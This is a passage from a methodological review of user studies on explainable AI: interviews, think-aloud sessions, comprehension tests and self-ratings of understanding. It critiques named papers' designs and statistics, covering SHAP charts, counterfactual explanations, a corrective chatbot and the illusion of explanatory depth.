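For 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000, the researchers replaced the real age with 38, the average in the data. Missing values are often filled in with an average. The model learned to associate being 38 with a high income, and its predictions spiked at that age.

One participant noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart correctly showed that the model favoured 38-year-olds, and this participant could probably have predicted the model's output for someone that age. But the participant didn't question whether the pattern was real. Another participant ran a separate statistical test, found that its result for age agreed with SHAP's, and gave the highest confidence ratings. The test used the same altered data, so it could not reveal the fault.

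| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Participants who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Set age to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Listed "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" separately | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant facts | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 of 11 |
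| Outdated data | Asked if the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, although these counts give 2.6. The last two problems were not faults planted in the data, and asking whether a 1994 model would work today nearly reveals the answer. Participants found an average of one of the four planted faults. The scoring was also lenient, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as finding a problem. Participants' average confidence that they understood the charts was still 5.6 out of 7.

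The survey asked what the axes of the charts meant. The scores on these charts are amounts that the model adds to a running total, which it then converts into a probability p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = starting value + sum of the scores

A score of +0.5 raises p from 50% to 62% when added to a total of 0, but only from 12% to 18% when added to a total of −2. For each of three kinds of chart, about half of respondents did not understand the score axis at all. They often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the true answers. Only 5.6% described the axis accurately on charts of single decisions, and 1.9% on each of the other two kinds. The paper doesn't give the number of answers behind these percentages, and no whole number of people out of 197 rounds to 1.9%.

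In the survey, respondents' rated confidence in understanding the charts correlated at 0.49 with their accuracy on four multiple-choice questions, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. But these questions tested chart reading, such as identifying which fact ranked third in importance. Someone could answer that correctly without knowing what the scores meant.

Respondents who saw the rearranged charts were less confident in the model, so they did react to the content. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and no less willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

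### From a recording to a theme

These interviews are usually semi-structured, meaning the researcher prepares questions but can adapt them to the conversation. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), for example, researchers could change the order or wording. They asked people how they used explanations and what makes a good one. These questions are useful for learning about practice, but they don't test whether people understand the explanations.

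Researchers can follow people's reasoning during a task by asking them to think aloud, or say what they are thinking as they work. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) had 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists think aloud as they explored Titanic passenger data and SHAP charts for a model that predicted who survived. The researchers occasionally prompted them to keep talking.

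Software then produces a transcript, which the researchers correct by hand. In the next step, called coding, they attach short labels to passages and group the labels into themes. Naqvi and colleagues, for example, grouped the label "relied more on plots than intuition" with others under the statement that novices treated SHAP's output as accurate and sufficient. That statement was part of a broader theme, that novices took SHAP as the truth while experts took it as something to check.

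Two coders may interpret the same remark differently. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 answers as suspicious of the model, and they give the same label to 90 answers. If they had each picked their 10 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

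Kaur and colleagues report perfect agreement between coders (a kappa of 1) on suspicions in the survey, based on 12% of the data, or about 24 respondents. Few people voiced any suspicion, so this check probably included only a handful who did. For the descriptions of the axes, three researchers revised their coding until they all agreed, which doesn't measure how often they would have agreed independently. Naqvi and colleagues did not calculate agreement, because they used codes to develop themes and not as fixed categories. This is reasonable for showing that a way of thinking exists, but when researchers report what percentage of people think that way, readers need to know whether another coder would have reached a similar count.

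### Leading and revealing questions

"Did the chart help you understand?" is a leading question, because it suggests the answer and polite people are more likely to say yes. Some published rating items have the same fault, such as "This explanation helps me completely understand why the AI system made the prediction", which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found in their review.

Interviewers learn more by asking "What would you check next, and why?" Someone who distrusts the spike at 38 might want to count how many people in the data are that age, while someone who believes it might move on to education. Both answers show what the person thinks the chart means, and neither is obviously the one the interviewer wants.

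Naqvi and colleagues' final interview included both types of question. They asked whether the SHAP charts had directly influenced participants' answers, and then asked for a specific answer that the charts had influenced. The researchers can compare the second reply with the recording, although the question still implies that such an answer exists.

Asking how someone reached an answer can also expose a false rule behind it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about charts that explained a credit decision. They asked questions with known answers, and after each one asked participants to explain their reasoning. One participant said that three facts had counted against the applicant, so their values must be low and should go up. But a high value can also count against an applicant, such as a large number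 of existing loans. With a different applicant, the same rule could produce the right answer by luck, and the mistake would not show in a score alone.

### How much a small study can show

Interview studies are usually small. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a literature survey in which only eight of 27 purely qualitative studies included lay people, and those eight had a median of 11 participants. Researchers usually defend small samples by citing saturation, the point at which further interviews add no new themes. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), which interviewed 20 people about explanations but did not test their understanding, cites earlier research that often found saturation within 9 to 17 interviews.

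This defence works for finding misreadings but not for estimating how common they are. If one data scientist in five misreads a chart in a certain way, the chance that at least one of eleven will do so is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or 91%. For a misreading made by one in twenty, the chance is 43%. If four of eleven people find a fault, the share among all data scientists could plausibly be from 15% to 65%, even if the eleven were a random sample. A survey can narrow that range, which is why Kaur and colleagues added one. Xuan and colleagues likewise followed their nine interviews with an online study of 316 people.

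Everyone in the 2020 sessions and survey had an explanation tool, so the results can't show whether the tools caused people to miss faults. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) therefore included a group without tools in an experiment with 119 practitioners. People who had fixed charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as people without tools, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. Lower confidence tended to go with more accurate answers, the opposite of the 2020 survey, possibly because people could answer the 2020 questions by reading a chart, while the 2024 questions required them to reason about the data and model.

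### The effects of being watched and questioned

People may hide their confusion from a researcher in the room or study the charts more carefully because someone is watching. One participant in the 2020 sessions was still willing to criticise the tool, objecting that it was a visualisation and not an explanation.

An interviewer can also notice problems that a written test misses. Naqvi and colleagues first recruited from 400 people with high scores on a multiple-choice test of AI knowledge. In the interviews, the researchers found that most of these participants knew less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. They discarded that round and recruited again through university newsletters, industry groups and personal contacts.

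Thinking aloud takes effort and, as in the food experiment, may change how people use explanations. Some novices in the Titanic study misread the denser charts at first but became noticeably more accurate by the end. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the improvement to thinking aloud, but practice could have had the same effect. A comparison group that worked in silence would help separate the two.

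People may also invent reasons for a judgement after making it, so a fluent reason is weak evidence of understanding. One survey respondent in the 2020 study defended the model's higher income predictions for widowed people by saying they are more likely to inherit. Another built a plausible account of a high earner from charts whose labels the researchers had rearranged.

Recording people's thoughts during the task gives them less time to make things up. When an interview has to come later, notes made at the time can help. McAreavey and colleagues studied 18 people who used a smart heating system at home for seven weeks, and discussed some of their diary entries with them in the final interviews. The researchers found no incorrect mental models of the system's AI, but they judged this from conversations, often with both members of a couple. When one partner explained the system and the other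 agreed, only the first had shown any understanding.

### Testing and asking in two studies from 2026

Naqvi and colleagues tested participants' understanding with ten multiple-choice questions about the data, the model and the explanations, which participants answered after exploring the charts. Novices got 81% right and experts 74%, and both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Naqvi and colleagues treat the novices as having done better, but individual scores varied so much that a seven-point gap between such small groups could easily be due to chance.

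The transcripts contain errors that don't show up in the averages. One novice recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, while another correctly said that women were. The paper quotes the first remark to illustrate how novices compare charts, but doesn't mention that it is backwards. The novice may have just misspoken, and a follow-up question could have settled this.

Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, came closer to only asking. They studied DashAI, a program that lets people build models without programming, with ten novices and ten experts. Participants watched a video on how to read three kinds of chart, then produced the charts and interpreted them aloud. Success rates ranged from 80% to 100%. By the stated criterion, participants succeeded if the chart appeared and they interpreted it aloud, even if their interpretation was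 wrong. According to the appendix, half the participants were assigned the tasks with separate charts and the other half the task with combined charts, so the 80% probably means eight people out of ten.

The participants also completed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and a questionnaire on trust. Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations made the system seem more predictable and people feel more confident. But everyone received explanations and nobody gave ratings beforehand, so the study can't show an improvement. Abarca and colleagues also say that novices rated the explanations "accurate", but the item is about whether the explanations show how accurate the model is. If they had recorded whether each spoken interpretation was correct, they could have compared the ratings with what people understood.

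## Asking what an explanation does and does not say

In a 2020 survey, Kaur and colleagues asked which fact ranked third in importance, a question people could answer by reading the chart. A person can answer such questions perfectly and still draw conclusions that the chart doesn't support. For example, a chart may rank income as the most important fact in a credit model without showing whether one applicant's income helped or hurt her.

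Researchers call it over-generalising when people assume that an explanation of one decision applies to every decision. A refused applicant does this if she learns that the length of the loan mattered most in her case and assumes that it matters most for everyone. People also make the opposite mistake and read a ranking of factors for the whole model as an account of their own case.

### Questions with and without an answer

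*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2025) tested for such misreadings by asking people about both the information an explanation states and the information it leaves unspecified. Before writing these questions, a researcher has to work out what each kind of explanation covers. The table is based on a longer one in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025).

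| Explanation | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each fact contributed to one output | How facts interact, and which matter most overall |
| Counterfactual | Changes that would alter one output | How those changes would affect other outputs |
| Ranking of facts | How much each fact matters overall | How much each fact mattered in one case |
| Most similar cases | The closest past examples | Patterns across the whole model |

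Here is a pair of statements about one loan explanation. For each, the possible replies are "true", "false" and "it does not say".

> The model refused your request for €20,000 over five years. If you had asked for €14,000 and nothing else had changed, it would have approved the loan.
>
> 1. The model would have refused a request for €14,000 over five years.
> 2. Your missed payment counted towards the refusal.

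The explanation is enough to show that the first statement is false. The right reply to the second is "it does not say", because two different models would fit the explanation. One refuses every request above €14,000, whoever makes it, so the missed payment played no part. The other applies that limit only to people who have missed a payment. A question writer can check any statement the same way. If it is true of one model that fits the explanation and false of another, the right reply is "it does not say".

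### Four explanations of a health prediction

Xuan and colleagues recruited 200 adults in the UK through an online platform. Most (79%) reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about models that used seven facts, such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a disease. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts, for 101 participants and a decision tree for the other 99. Both models are simple enough that the researchers could be sure the explanations were correct, so any mistake had to come from the reader or the question.

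Everyone saw four explanations in random order:

- a bar chart that ranked the facts by their overall importance
- a decision map, which showed how one person's result would change as two of the facts varied
- a counterfactual explanation
- the model itself, as an equation with its weights or as a drawing of the tree.

Each explanation concerned a new person and supposedly a new disease, which stopped participants from carrying information over from the last one. Participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and how easy the explanation was to understand.

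The unanswerable statement for both the decision map and the counterfactual was that BMI and glucose had influenced this person's result more than any other facts. Each explanation covered only those two facts, so it didn't show how their influence compared with that of the other five.

| Explanation | Ease, in points above the model itself (7-point scale) | Correct on stated information | Correct on unstated information |
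|---|---|---|---|
| Decision map | +2.3 | 85% | 24% |
| Ranking of facts | +1.8 | 68% | 20% |
| Counterfactual | +1.4 | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 0 | 50% | 27% |

The 39% in the last column appears in the paper, and the other three figures there follow from its regression coefficients. On average, people judged 64% of the answerable statements and 28% of the unanswerable ones correctly. Guessing at random among the three options would have scored 33%.

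Average confidence was 72 for the answerable statements and 67 for the unanswerable ones, a small drop given how much accuracy fell. With all four explanations, people who judged an answerable statement correctly were more confident than those who got it wrong. For unanswerable statements, the people who got it wrong were more confident, and the difference was significant for the ranking and the model itself. Xuan and colleagues call this overconfidence. The pattern could also arise if some people chose "cannot infer" to mean that they didn't know, and so reported low confidence.

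### Were the easiest explanations misread most?

The results only partly support Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that explanations people find easy are also more misleading. The two explanations rated easiest do have the lowest scores on unstated information, but neither differed significantly from the model itself, which people found by far the hardest to understand. Only the counterfactual stood out, and its ease ratings were closer to the ranking's than to the model's. If difficulty protected people from misreading, the model itself should have had the best score in the last column.

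The statements also differed between explanations. For the ranking, people who saw the logistic regression judged whether a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart showed how important each fact was but not its direction, so they may have relied on the common knowledge that being overweight raises the risk. That would explain both the lowest score in the table and the high confidence of those who got it wrong. The second loan statement above has the same weakness.

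It is debatable whether the explanation left out any information about the model itself. One statement claimed that increasing a person's blood pressure and BMI would lower the predicted risk. Participants could see the weights, so they could have worked out the effect of any particular change. "Cannot infer" was presumably correct because one weight raises the predicted risk, the other lowers it, and the statement didn't give the size of either increase. This tests whether people notice a vague statement rather than a gap in the explanation.

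The comparison between the decision map and the counterfactual avoids these problems, because the unanswerable statement was the same for both. People found the map easier than the counterfactual, but were significantly worse at recognising that it didn't support the statement (24% against 39%). This is the best evidence for the conclusion, but it comes from one pair of explanations and one statement. The pattern also didn't hold between people, since those who understood more of the stated information did not do significantly better or worse on the unstated information.

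### Correcting a misreading in conversation

Xuan and colleagues doubt that printing an explanation's limits next to it would be enough, because an explanation leaves out so much that a full list would overwhelm people. Readers would also have to understand and apply each item. A warning also leaves people's questions unanswered. The researchers propose pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps. For example, someone whose chart shows cholesterol as the largest contributor to their heart risk may think that lowering it would be enough. A counterfactual might show that the prediction would change only if they both lowered their blood pressure and exercised more.

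*Explanation Navigator*, the 2026 paper by Xuan and colleagues, tests both ideas with a chatbot. In its interviews, people who received further explanations often kept their first misreading, so the chatbot corrects the misreading before it offers anything new. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.1, identifies what the user's question is about.
2. It compares this with notes that the researchers wrote on the explanation currently on the screen. The notes cover its purpose, how the software produces it, and which conclusions it can't support.
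3. If the question goes beyond those limits, the chatbot explains why this explanation can't answer it.
4. It then shows an explanation that can, and describes why that one is suitable.

Suppose an applicant is looking at what-if curves, which show how her credit score would change if one fact varied and the rest stayed the same. She asks which fact mattered most. The chatbot replies that the curves can't rank the facts because each curve varies only one, then shows her a feature attribution. Separate software calculates the charts, so the language model can't invent their values. The model can still choose the wrong tool, and in a check of 100 questions it chose correctly 83% of the time.

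The chatbot has to infer a misreading from an applicant's question. It treats an applicant who asks which fact mattered most the same way whether she believes the steepest curve shows it or is asking because she has realised that the curves don't.

In the main experiment, 316 people studied explanations of credit decisions for two sample applicants. Half saw feature attributions and half saw what-if curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group had a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and a third had the full chatbot. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each sample applicant. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using a chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four questions. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

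| Correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot explains limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, answerable questions | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| Attribution, unanswerable questions | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16% | 34% | 61% |

On the answerable questions about curves, the group with the full chatbot scored 13 points higher than the group with only the explanation. Two of the paper's overall accuracy figures for attributions (49% and 76%) don't match the scores in its table, which imply 44% and 72%.

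Some of the improvement over the group without a chatbot may come from extra study, since the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the whole experiment and the others about 10. The chatbot groups were also told to find out what the explanation could and couldn't provide, which nearly told them what they would be tested on. Neither the time nor the instructions explain why the group with the full chatbot did better than the group with the limited one, because the two were almost identical in both respects. Showing people where to find the answer seems to have helped them remember which explanation couldn't provide it. However, no group received the second explanation without the account of limits, so the experiment can't show whether step 3 was necessary. Xuan and colleagues left that group out because a similar chatbot had failed to correct misreadings in the interviews, which included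 only nine people.

People with the full chatbot recognised far more of the unanswerable questions, but they did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand. People who learned only about the limits had a better grasp of what the charts left out, and they rated the attributions as less detailed than people with no chatbot did, although both groups saw the same charts.

### When people avoid "it does not say"

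In most tests, every question has an answer. A participant may therefore assume that "it does not say" is a trick option or an admission of failure, and pick "true" or "false" even if she suspects the explanation doesn't establish either. Her low score would then reflect her test-taking habits.

Psychologists have seen such reluctance in logic problems. For example, we can't conclude whether any bankers are tall from "all bankers are careful" and "some careful people are tall". *When Does a Reasoner Respond*, an experiment with 139 people, found that participants answered "no valid conclusion" less often than logic required, though more often when it was correct than when it wasn't. They used the answer more as the experiment went on, whether or not a conclusion followed, so they seem to have grown used to it without getting better at judging when it applied.

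A study can separate reluctance to choose "it does not say" from misunderstanding by counting how often people choose it when the explanation does contain the answer. People who are only reluctant will choose it rarely, and mostly when the answer is missing, while people who can't tell what the explanation covers will choose it about equally often whether or not the answer is there.

The 2025 study gives enough figures for a rough version of this check. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.875 of their eight answers, although it was correct for four. Based on the accuracy figures, about 1.11 of those choices were correct and about 0.76 were for statements that had an answer. People therefore chose it for 28% of the unanswerable statements and 19% of the answerable ones. The low total suggests that they were reluctant to choose it, which fits the objection. But the gap between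 the two rates is small, so they also had difficulty telling the two kinds of statement apart.

The same check weakens the claim about easy explanations. By this calculation, a little over half of all errors on answerable statements were "cannot infer". If that share was the same for each explanation, people chose "cannot infer" for about 8% of the answerable statements on the decision map, 25% on the counterfactual and 27% on the model itself. The corresponding rates for unanswerable statements were 24%, 39% and 27%. Readers of the decision map would then have told answerable from unanswerable statements about as well as readers of the counterfactual, and readers of the model itself not at all. Readers of the model itself would have been marked correct for being confused, because a confused reader who chooses "cannot infer" is right whenever the statement has no answer. The actual shares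 may differ, but others could calculate them from the survey data that Xuan and colleagues have published.

The chatbot experiment's results are harder to attribute to people's willingness to reply "cannot tell". Someone who gave that reply to all ten questions would have scored 60% overall, more than the group that learned only about the limits of the curves (49%). But if the full chatbot had simply made people readier to reply "cannot tell", their scores on the answerable questions should have fallen, and they rose. Reluctance to give that reply is also a weaker explanation for the low scores of the people without a chatbot, because the introduction told everyone they would be judging whether the chart gave enough information.

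Researchers could check this more directly by asking people the same kinds of question about something familiar, such as a bus timetable that lists departure times but not fares. If people readily reply "it does not say" when asked the price of a ticket, but not when asked whether the missed payment counted, unfamiliarity with the reply can't be the reason. Researchers could also split each question in two, asking first whether the explanation contains the answer and then what the answer is. This would make everyone consider whether there was an answer, without having to pick an odd-looking option from a list.

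## Ratings before and after people are tested

Studies of AI explanations usually ask people to rate their understanding once. Researchers can also ask for the same rating several times, with a task in between. Suppose a loan officer rates her understanding of the bank's model at 6 out of 7, tries to write down how it works, and then gives herself a 3. She now thinks her first rating was too high, and researchers can learn this without grading her explanation.

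The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced this method in 2002. They used it to demonstrate the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate how well they understand something until they have to explain it.

### Zippers and can openers

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They also answered a diagnostic question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

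*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that participants gave a new rating after each of these steps, but always rated the knowledge they had started with, so the ratings excluded anything they learned along the way. Someone who had just read an expert's account of zippers, for example, could still give a low rating if she knew little at the start.

Ratings fell substantially, and participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Gaviria and Corredor cite a later estimate, based on two of the original studies, of a fall of about half a standard deviation. The fall was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) describes the illusion as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts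 and narratives. People therefore don't simply lower their ratings whenever they are asked twice.

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, which Ylikoski summarises. First, people may confuse what they remember with what they can work out while looking at the object. Second, they may mistake one level of a mechanism for the whole. For example, a driver who knows that the brakes stop the car may feel that she understands brakes, although she knows nothing about brake lines or pads. Third, explanations have no obvious end point, so it is harder for people to tell whether an explanation is complete than whether they have named a capital. Fourth, people rarely explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from.

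Psychologists still disagree about why people overestimate their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite earlier research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. They suggest that people's ratings partly reflect what they feel they ought to know.

The first rating may also be too high because people misread the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker, who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Someone might likewise rate her understanding of a zipper as a 6 because she can use one. When asked to describe the mechanism, she realises what the researcher meant and lowers her rating, although she never overestimated how well she understood the mechanism.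 Silk-Eglit and Kurtz discuss a similar objection. Teaching people the scale beforehand should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

Some people may also rate their understanding highly at first because they don't expect anyone to check it. When Rozenblit and Keil warned some participants that they would be tested, their ratings still fell, but by less, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the Skeptophilia blog post *The illusion of understanding*.

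### The same design with a loan model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the procedure to explanations of a model in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* They suspected that SHAP charts would encourage the illusion because people might over-generalise from the few cases they saw. Because SHAP gives each fact a single number, people might also not notice that the effect of one fact depends on the others.

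Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending site. A random forest used seven facts about each borrower, such as credit history and number of dependents, to predict the risk of missed payments. The screen showed a table of 16 loan requests, each with its predicted risk as a percentage. Cells were red if the fact raised the predicted risk from a starting value of 32% and blue if it lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could load another 16 requests, or make up a borrower and see the prediction.

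Chromik and colleagues ran the study twice, with 40 people recruited through a university mailing list and with 107 online workers who had degrees. A moderator supervised each of the 40 by video call. The full procedure had five stages:

1. Participants studied 16 predictions without explanations. Only the online group did this.
2. They explored the explanations for up to ten minutes.
3. They wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions.
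4. They answered eight questions about what the model would predict.
5. They saw how many answers they had got right, with the model's prediction and a SHAP explanation for each borrower.

After every stage, participants rated their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. Chromik and colleagues had described three of the points: 1 meant being able to name the facts the model uses and what it predicts, 4 meant understanding which facts matter more than others, and 7 meant understanding the effects of particular values and how facts interact. These descriptions make the question harder to misread, but the researchers did not validate the scale in the ways expected of a questionnaire.

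| Average rating after | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
| 2. Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| 3. Writing an explanation | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| 4. Taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| 5. Seeing the results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group's average self-rating was already above 4 before they saw any explanations. It rose by a significant 0.42 points after they saw them, but no comparison group spent the same extra time with the predictions alone.

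By the end of the study, 77 of the 107 online participants and 25 of the 40 moderated ones rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations. Chromik and colleagues conclude that people showed an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that they overestimated how well they understood.

### What participants could predict

In six of the eight questions, participants chose which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall into, from 0–20% to 81–100%. In the other two, they picked the borrower with the highest or lowest predicted risk from a set of three. Someone guessing at random would therefore expect

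6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.2 + 0.67 ≈ 1.87

correct answers, which the paper gives as 1.86. The online group averaged 2.66 and the moderated group 2.85. Both did significantly better than guessing, but only by about one question.

Even this small advantage is less informative than it looks. The model's predictions for the six borrowers were 0%, 11%, 29%, 68%, 69% and 100%. A participant who chose 61–80% every time would have answered two of the six questions correctly. If she had guessed randomly on the last two questions, she would have averaged 2.67 correct answers overall, about the same as the online group.

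The size of the errors is better evidence that people had learned something. Online participants were off by 1.22 ranges on average and moderated ones by 1.07, while random guesses would be off by 1.7 and giving the same answer every time would be off by at least 1.5. Participants had a rough sense of which borrowers the model rated as risky, but they couldn't place them precisely.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments show what they found difficult. They scanned the colours for rules that always applied, and often based those rules on a few striking cases. One said it made no sense that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, apparently unaware that another fact, such as gender, also affected the risk. All six realised that facts interact, but they often misjudged how much. Some assumed that if two dependents raised the risk, more would raise it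 further, and called the model illogical when they found exceptions.

These mistakes fit the first two causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. With the table in view, a participant can find a reason for any prediction, and may mistake this for understanding the whole model. She also knows how each fact affects the prediction for a given borrower, which is the top level of the mechanism, but not the interactions that produce that effect.

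### An illusion or a bad mark?

In the original experiments, people lowered their ratings when they tried to explain something, before they got any feedback. The online participants' average rating, however, hardly changed when they wrote an explanation or took the test. It fell by 1.11 points in total after stage 2, and 0.99 points of that drop came after they saw their results.

The drop in ratings could be ordinary learning from feedback. A participant who reads that she matched the AI on three questions out of eight has new evidence about her understanding and can reasonably lower her rating. The size of the drop also depended on the score, as it should if people were responding to the evidence.

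The low final ratings don't prove that the earlier ones were wrong. By the researchers' description, someone who knows which facts matter most deserves a rating of 4. That person could still put a borrower with a predicted risk of 29% in the 0–20% range and get the answer wrong. Participants also weren't told what a good score would be. Online participants tended to lower their ratings even when they had five answers right, well over twice the number expected from guessing. They may have judged five out of eight as they would a school test score.

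At least some online participants did overestimate what they knew, since they were more confident in their individual predictions than moderated participants but got fewer right. The last stage also gave people eight more explanations to learn from, and Chromik and colleagues asked about their understanding at that moment, not their initial knowledge. Any learning should therefore have raised the ratings, so the fall may understate how far people revised their opinion of what they had known before. This is evidence of overconfidence in general, but only the moderated study supports the more specific claim that trying to explain a model reveals that overconfidence.

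In the moderated study, 19 of the 40 participants lowered their rating after writing an explanation, and the average fell by 0.65 points. Chromik and colleagues attribute the difference between the moderated and online studies to effort. Moderated participants spent 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 6.7 online, and explored the explanations for 9.8 minutes, compared with 3.8. Ylikoski describes the feeling of understanding as a signal that people can stop looking for information. If the online participants felt that they understood after about four minutes, they had little reason to keep exploring.

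But the moderator may also have affected the ratings directly, because people find it harder to claim they understand something well when a researcher has just watched them struggle to describe it. The two groups also came from different sources, and only the online group had given a rating before seeing the explanations, so they may have been reluctant to change it much. Randomly assigning people to work with or without a moderator would remove the difference in recruitment. Another group could see its score without first writing an explanation, to show how much of the final fall in ratings comes from feedback alone.

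In the moderated study, 85% of participants agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding, as did 69% online. One participant expected to understand the model much better after a second attempt. Chromik and colleagues suggest including similar exercises when introducing people to an AI system, so that they learn early that the model is more complex than its explanations make it look.

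### Changing the interface

Chromik and colleagues took their two types of test question from *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Participants in that experiment rated their understanding only once, so it can't show whether ratings fall after a test. But it has the comparison groups that the loan study lacked, and it shows which changes to an explanation affect people's scores and whether their ratings change with them.

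The 199 online participants studied an algorithm that decided who should be admitted to a master's programme. It added up weighted facts about each applicant and gave one of four verdicts, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Cheng and colleagues let some people change an applicant's details and watch the verdict change, while others could only browse 20 fixed profiles. They split each of these groups in two and showed one part the algorithm's workings, in a bar chart of how the weighted facts added up. A fifth group, the control, saw only a list of the facts the algorithm considered.

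Everyone then answered 12 questions. In some, they had to give the verdict on an applicant or pick which of several changes would most improve an applicant's chances. Three others hid the names of the facts so that prior knowledge couldn't help. One example is a question about the effect of raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70. Participants also rated their agreement with "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 to 7. The averages below follow from the paper's regression results.

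| What people saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Fixed profiles and workings | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Adjustable profile | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Adjustable profile and workings | 7.5 | 5.4 |

Adjustable profiles raised both people's test scores and their ratings of their own understanding. Showing the workings raised scores but left ratings almost unchanged, so a designer who relied on ratings would have missed the improvement. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the bar chart used to show the workings revealed how complex the algorithm was, or took so much effort to read that people lost confidence.

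The benefit of the workings is smaller than Cheng and colleagues report. They report about one extra correct answer from the workings and about two from adjustable profiles. They seem to have grouped the control participants with those who saw fixed profiles without workings, which lowers the baseline. In a comparison of the four interfaces alone, the workings added between 0.6 and 0.8 correct answers and adjustable profiles between 1.5 and 1.8. They also write that all four interfaces significantly improved scores, but in their results table the gain from fixed profiles without workings is not significant.

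Cheng and colleagues say participants used the interfaces to answer the questions. If the interface was still available during the quiz, people with adjustable profiles could have entered an applicant's details and read off the verdict, so part of their advantage may have come from looking up answers. They also spent about four minutes longer on the task than people with fixed profiles.

Scores and ratings were also linked to different traits. People with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly but did not rate their understanding higher. Reporting more experience with technology was linked to higher ratings, but not to better scores. Differences in ratings therefore partly reflected how people saw themselves rather than what they had learned about the algorithm.

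### Asking a chatbot how zippers work

Some research with chatbots has returned to the illusion's original subject, people's understanding of how things work. In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov and Felmer (2025) had 102 university students explain four things, including how zippers work. The experiment concerned their understanding of these topics, not of the AI. A student could learn from ChatGPT how a zipper closes without knowing how ChatGPT produced the answer.

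One group asked the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned texts that the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same texts without knowing where they came from, and a third group got no material. All the students rated how good an explanation they could give on a scale from 1 to 7, wrote the explanation, and then rated it.

Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than among students who read the same texts and 0.90 points more than among those who read nothing. The chatbot and reading groups received identical content, so the difference between them must come from how students obtained it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests as one reason that people may count what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge.

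*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same experiment, reports that the chatbot group also wrote shorter and less accurate explanations than the students who read the texts directly. The second rating was of the written explanation, not of what the student had known beforehand, so a larger fall could mean that the chatbot made students more confident at first, or that they wrote worse explanations and rated them lower accordingly. Both could have happened if students had only skimmed the chatbot's answers.

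## Ratings, predictions and stated rules compared in one experiment

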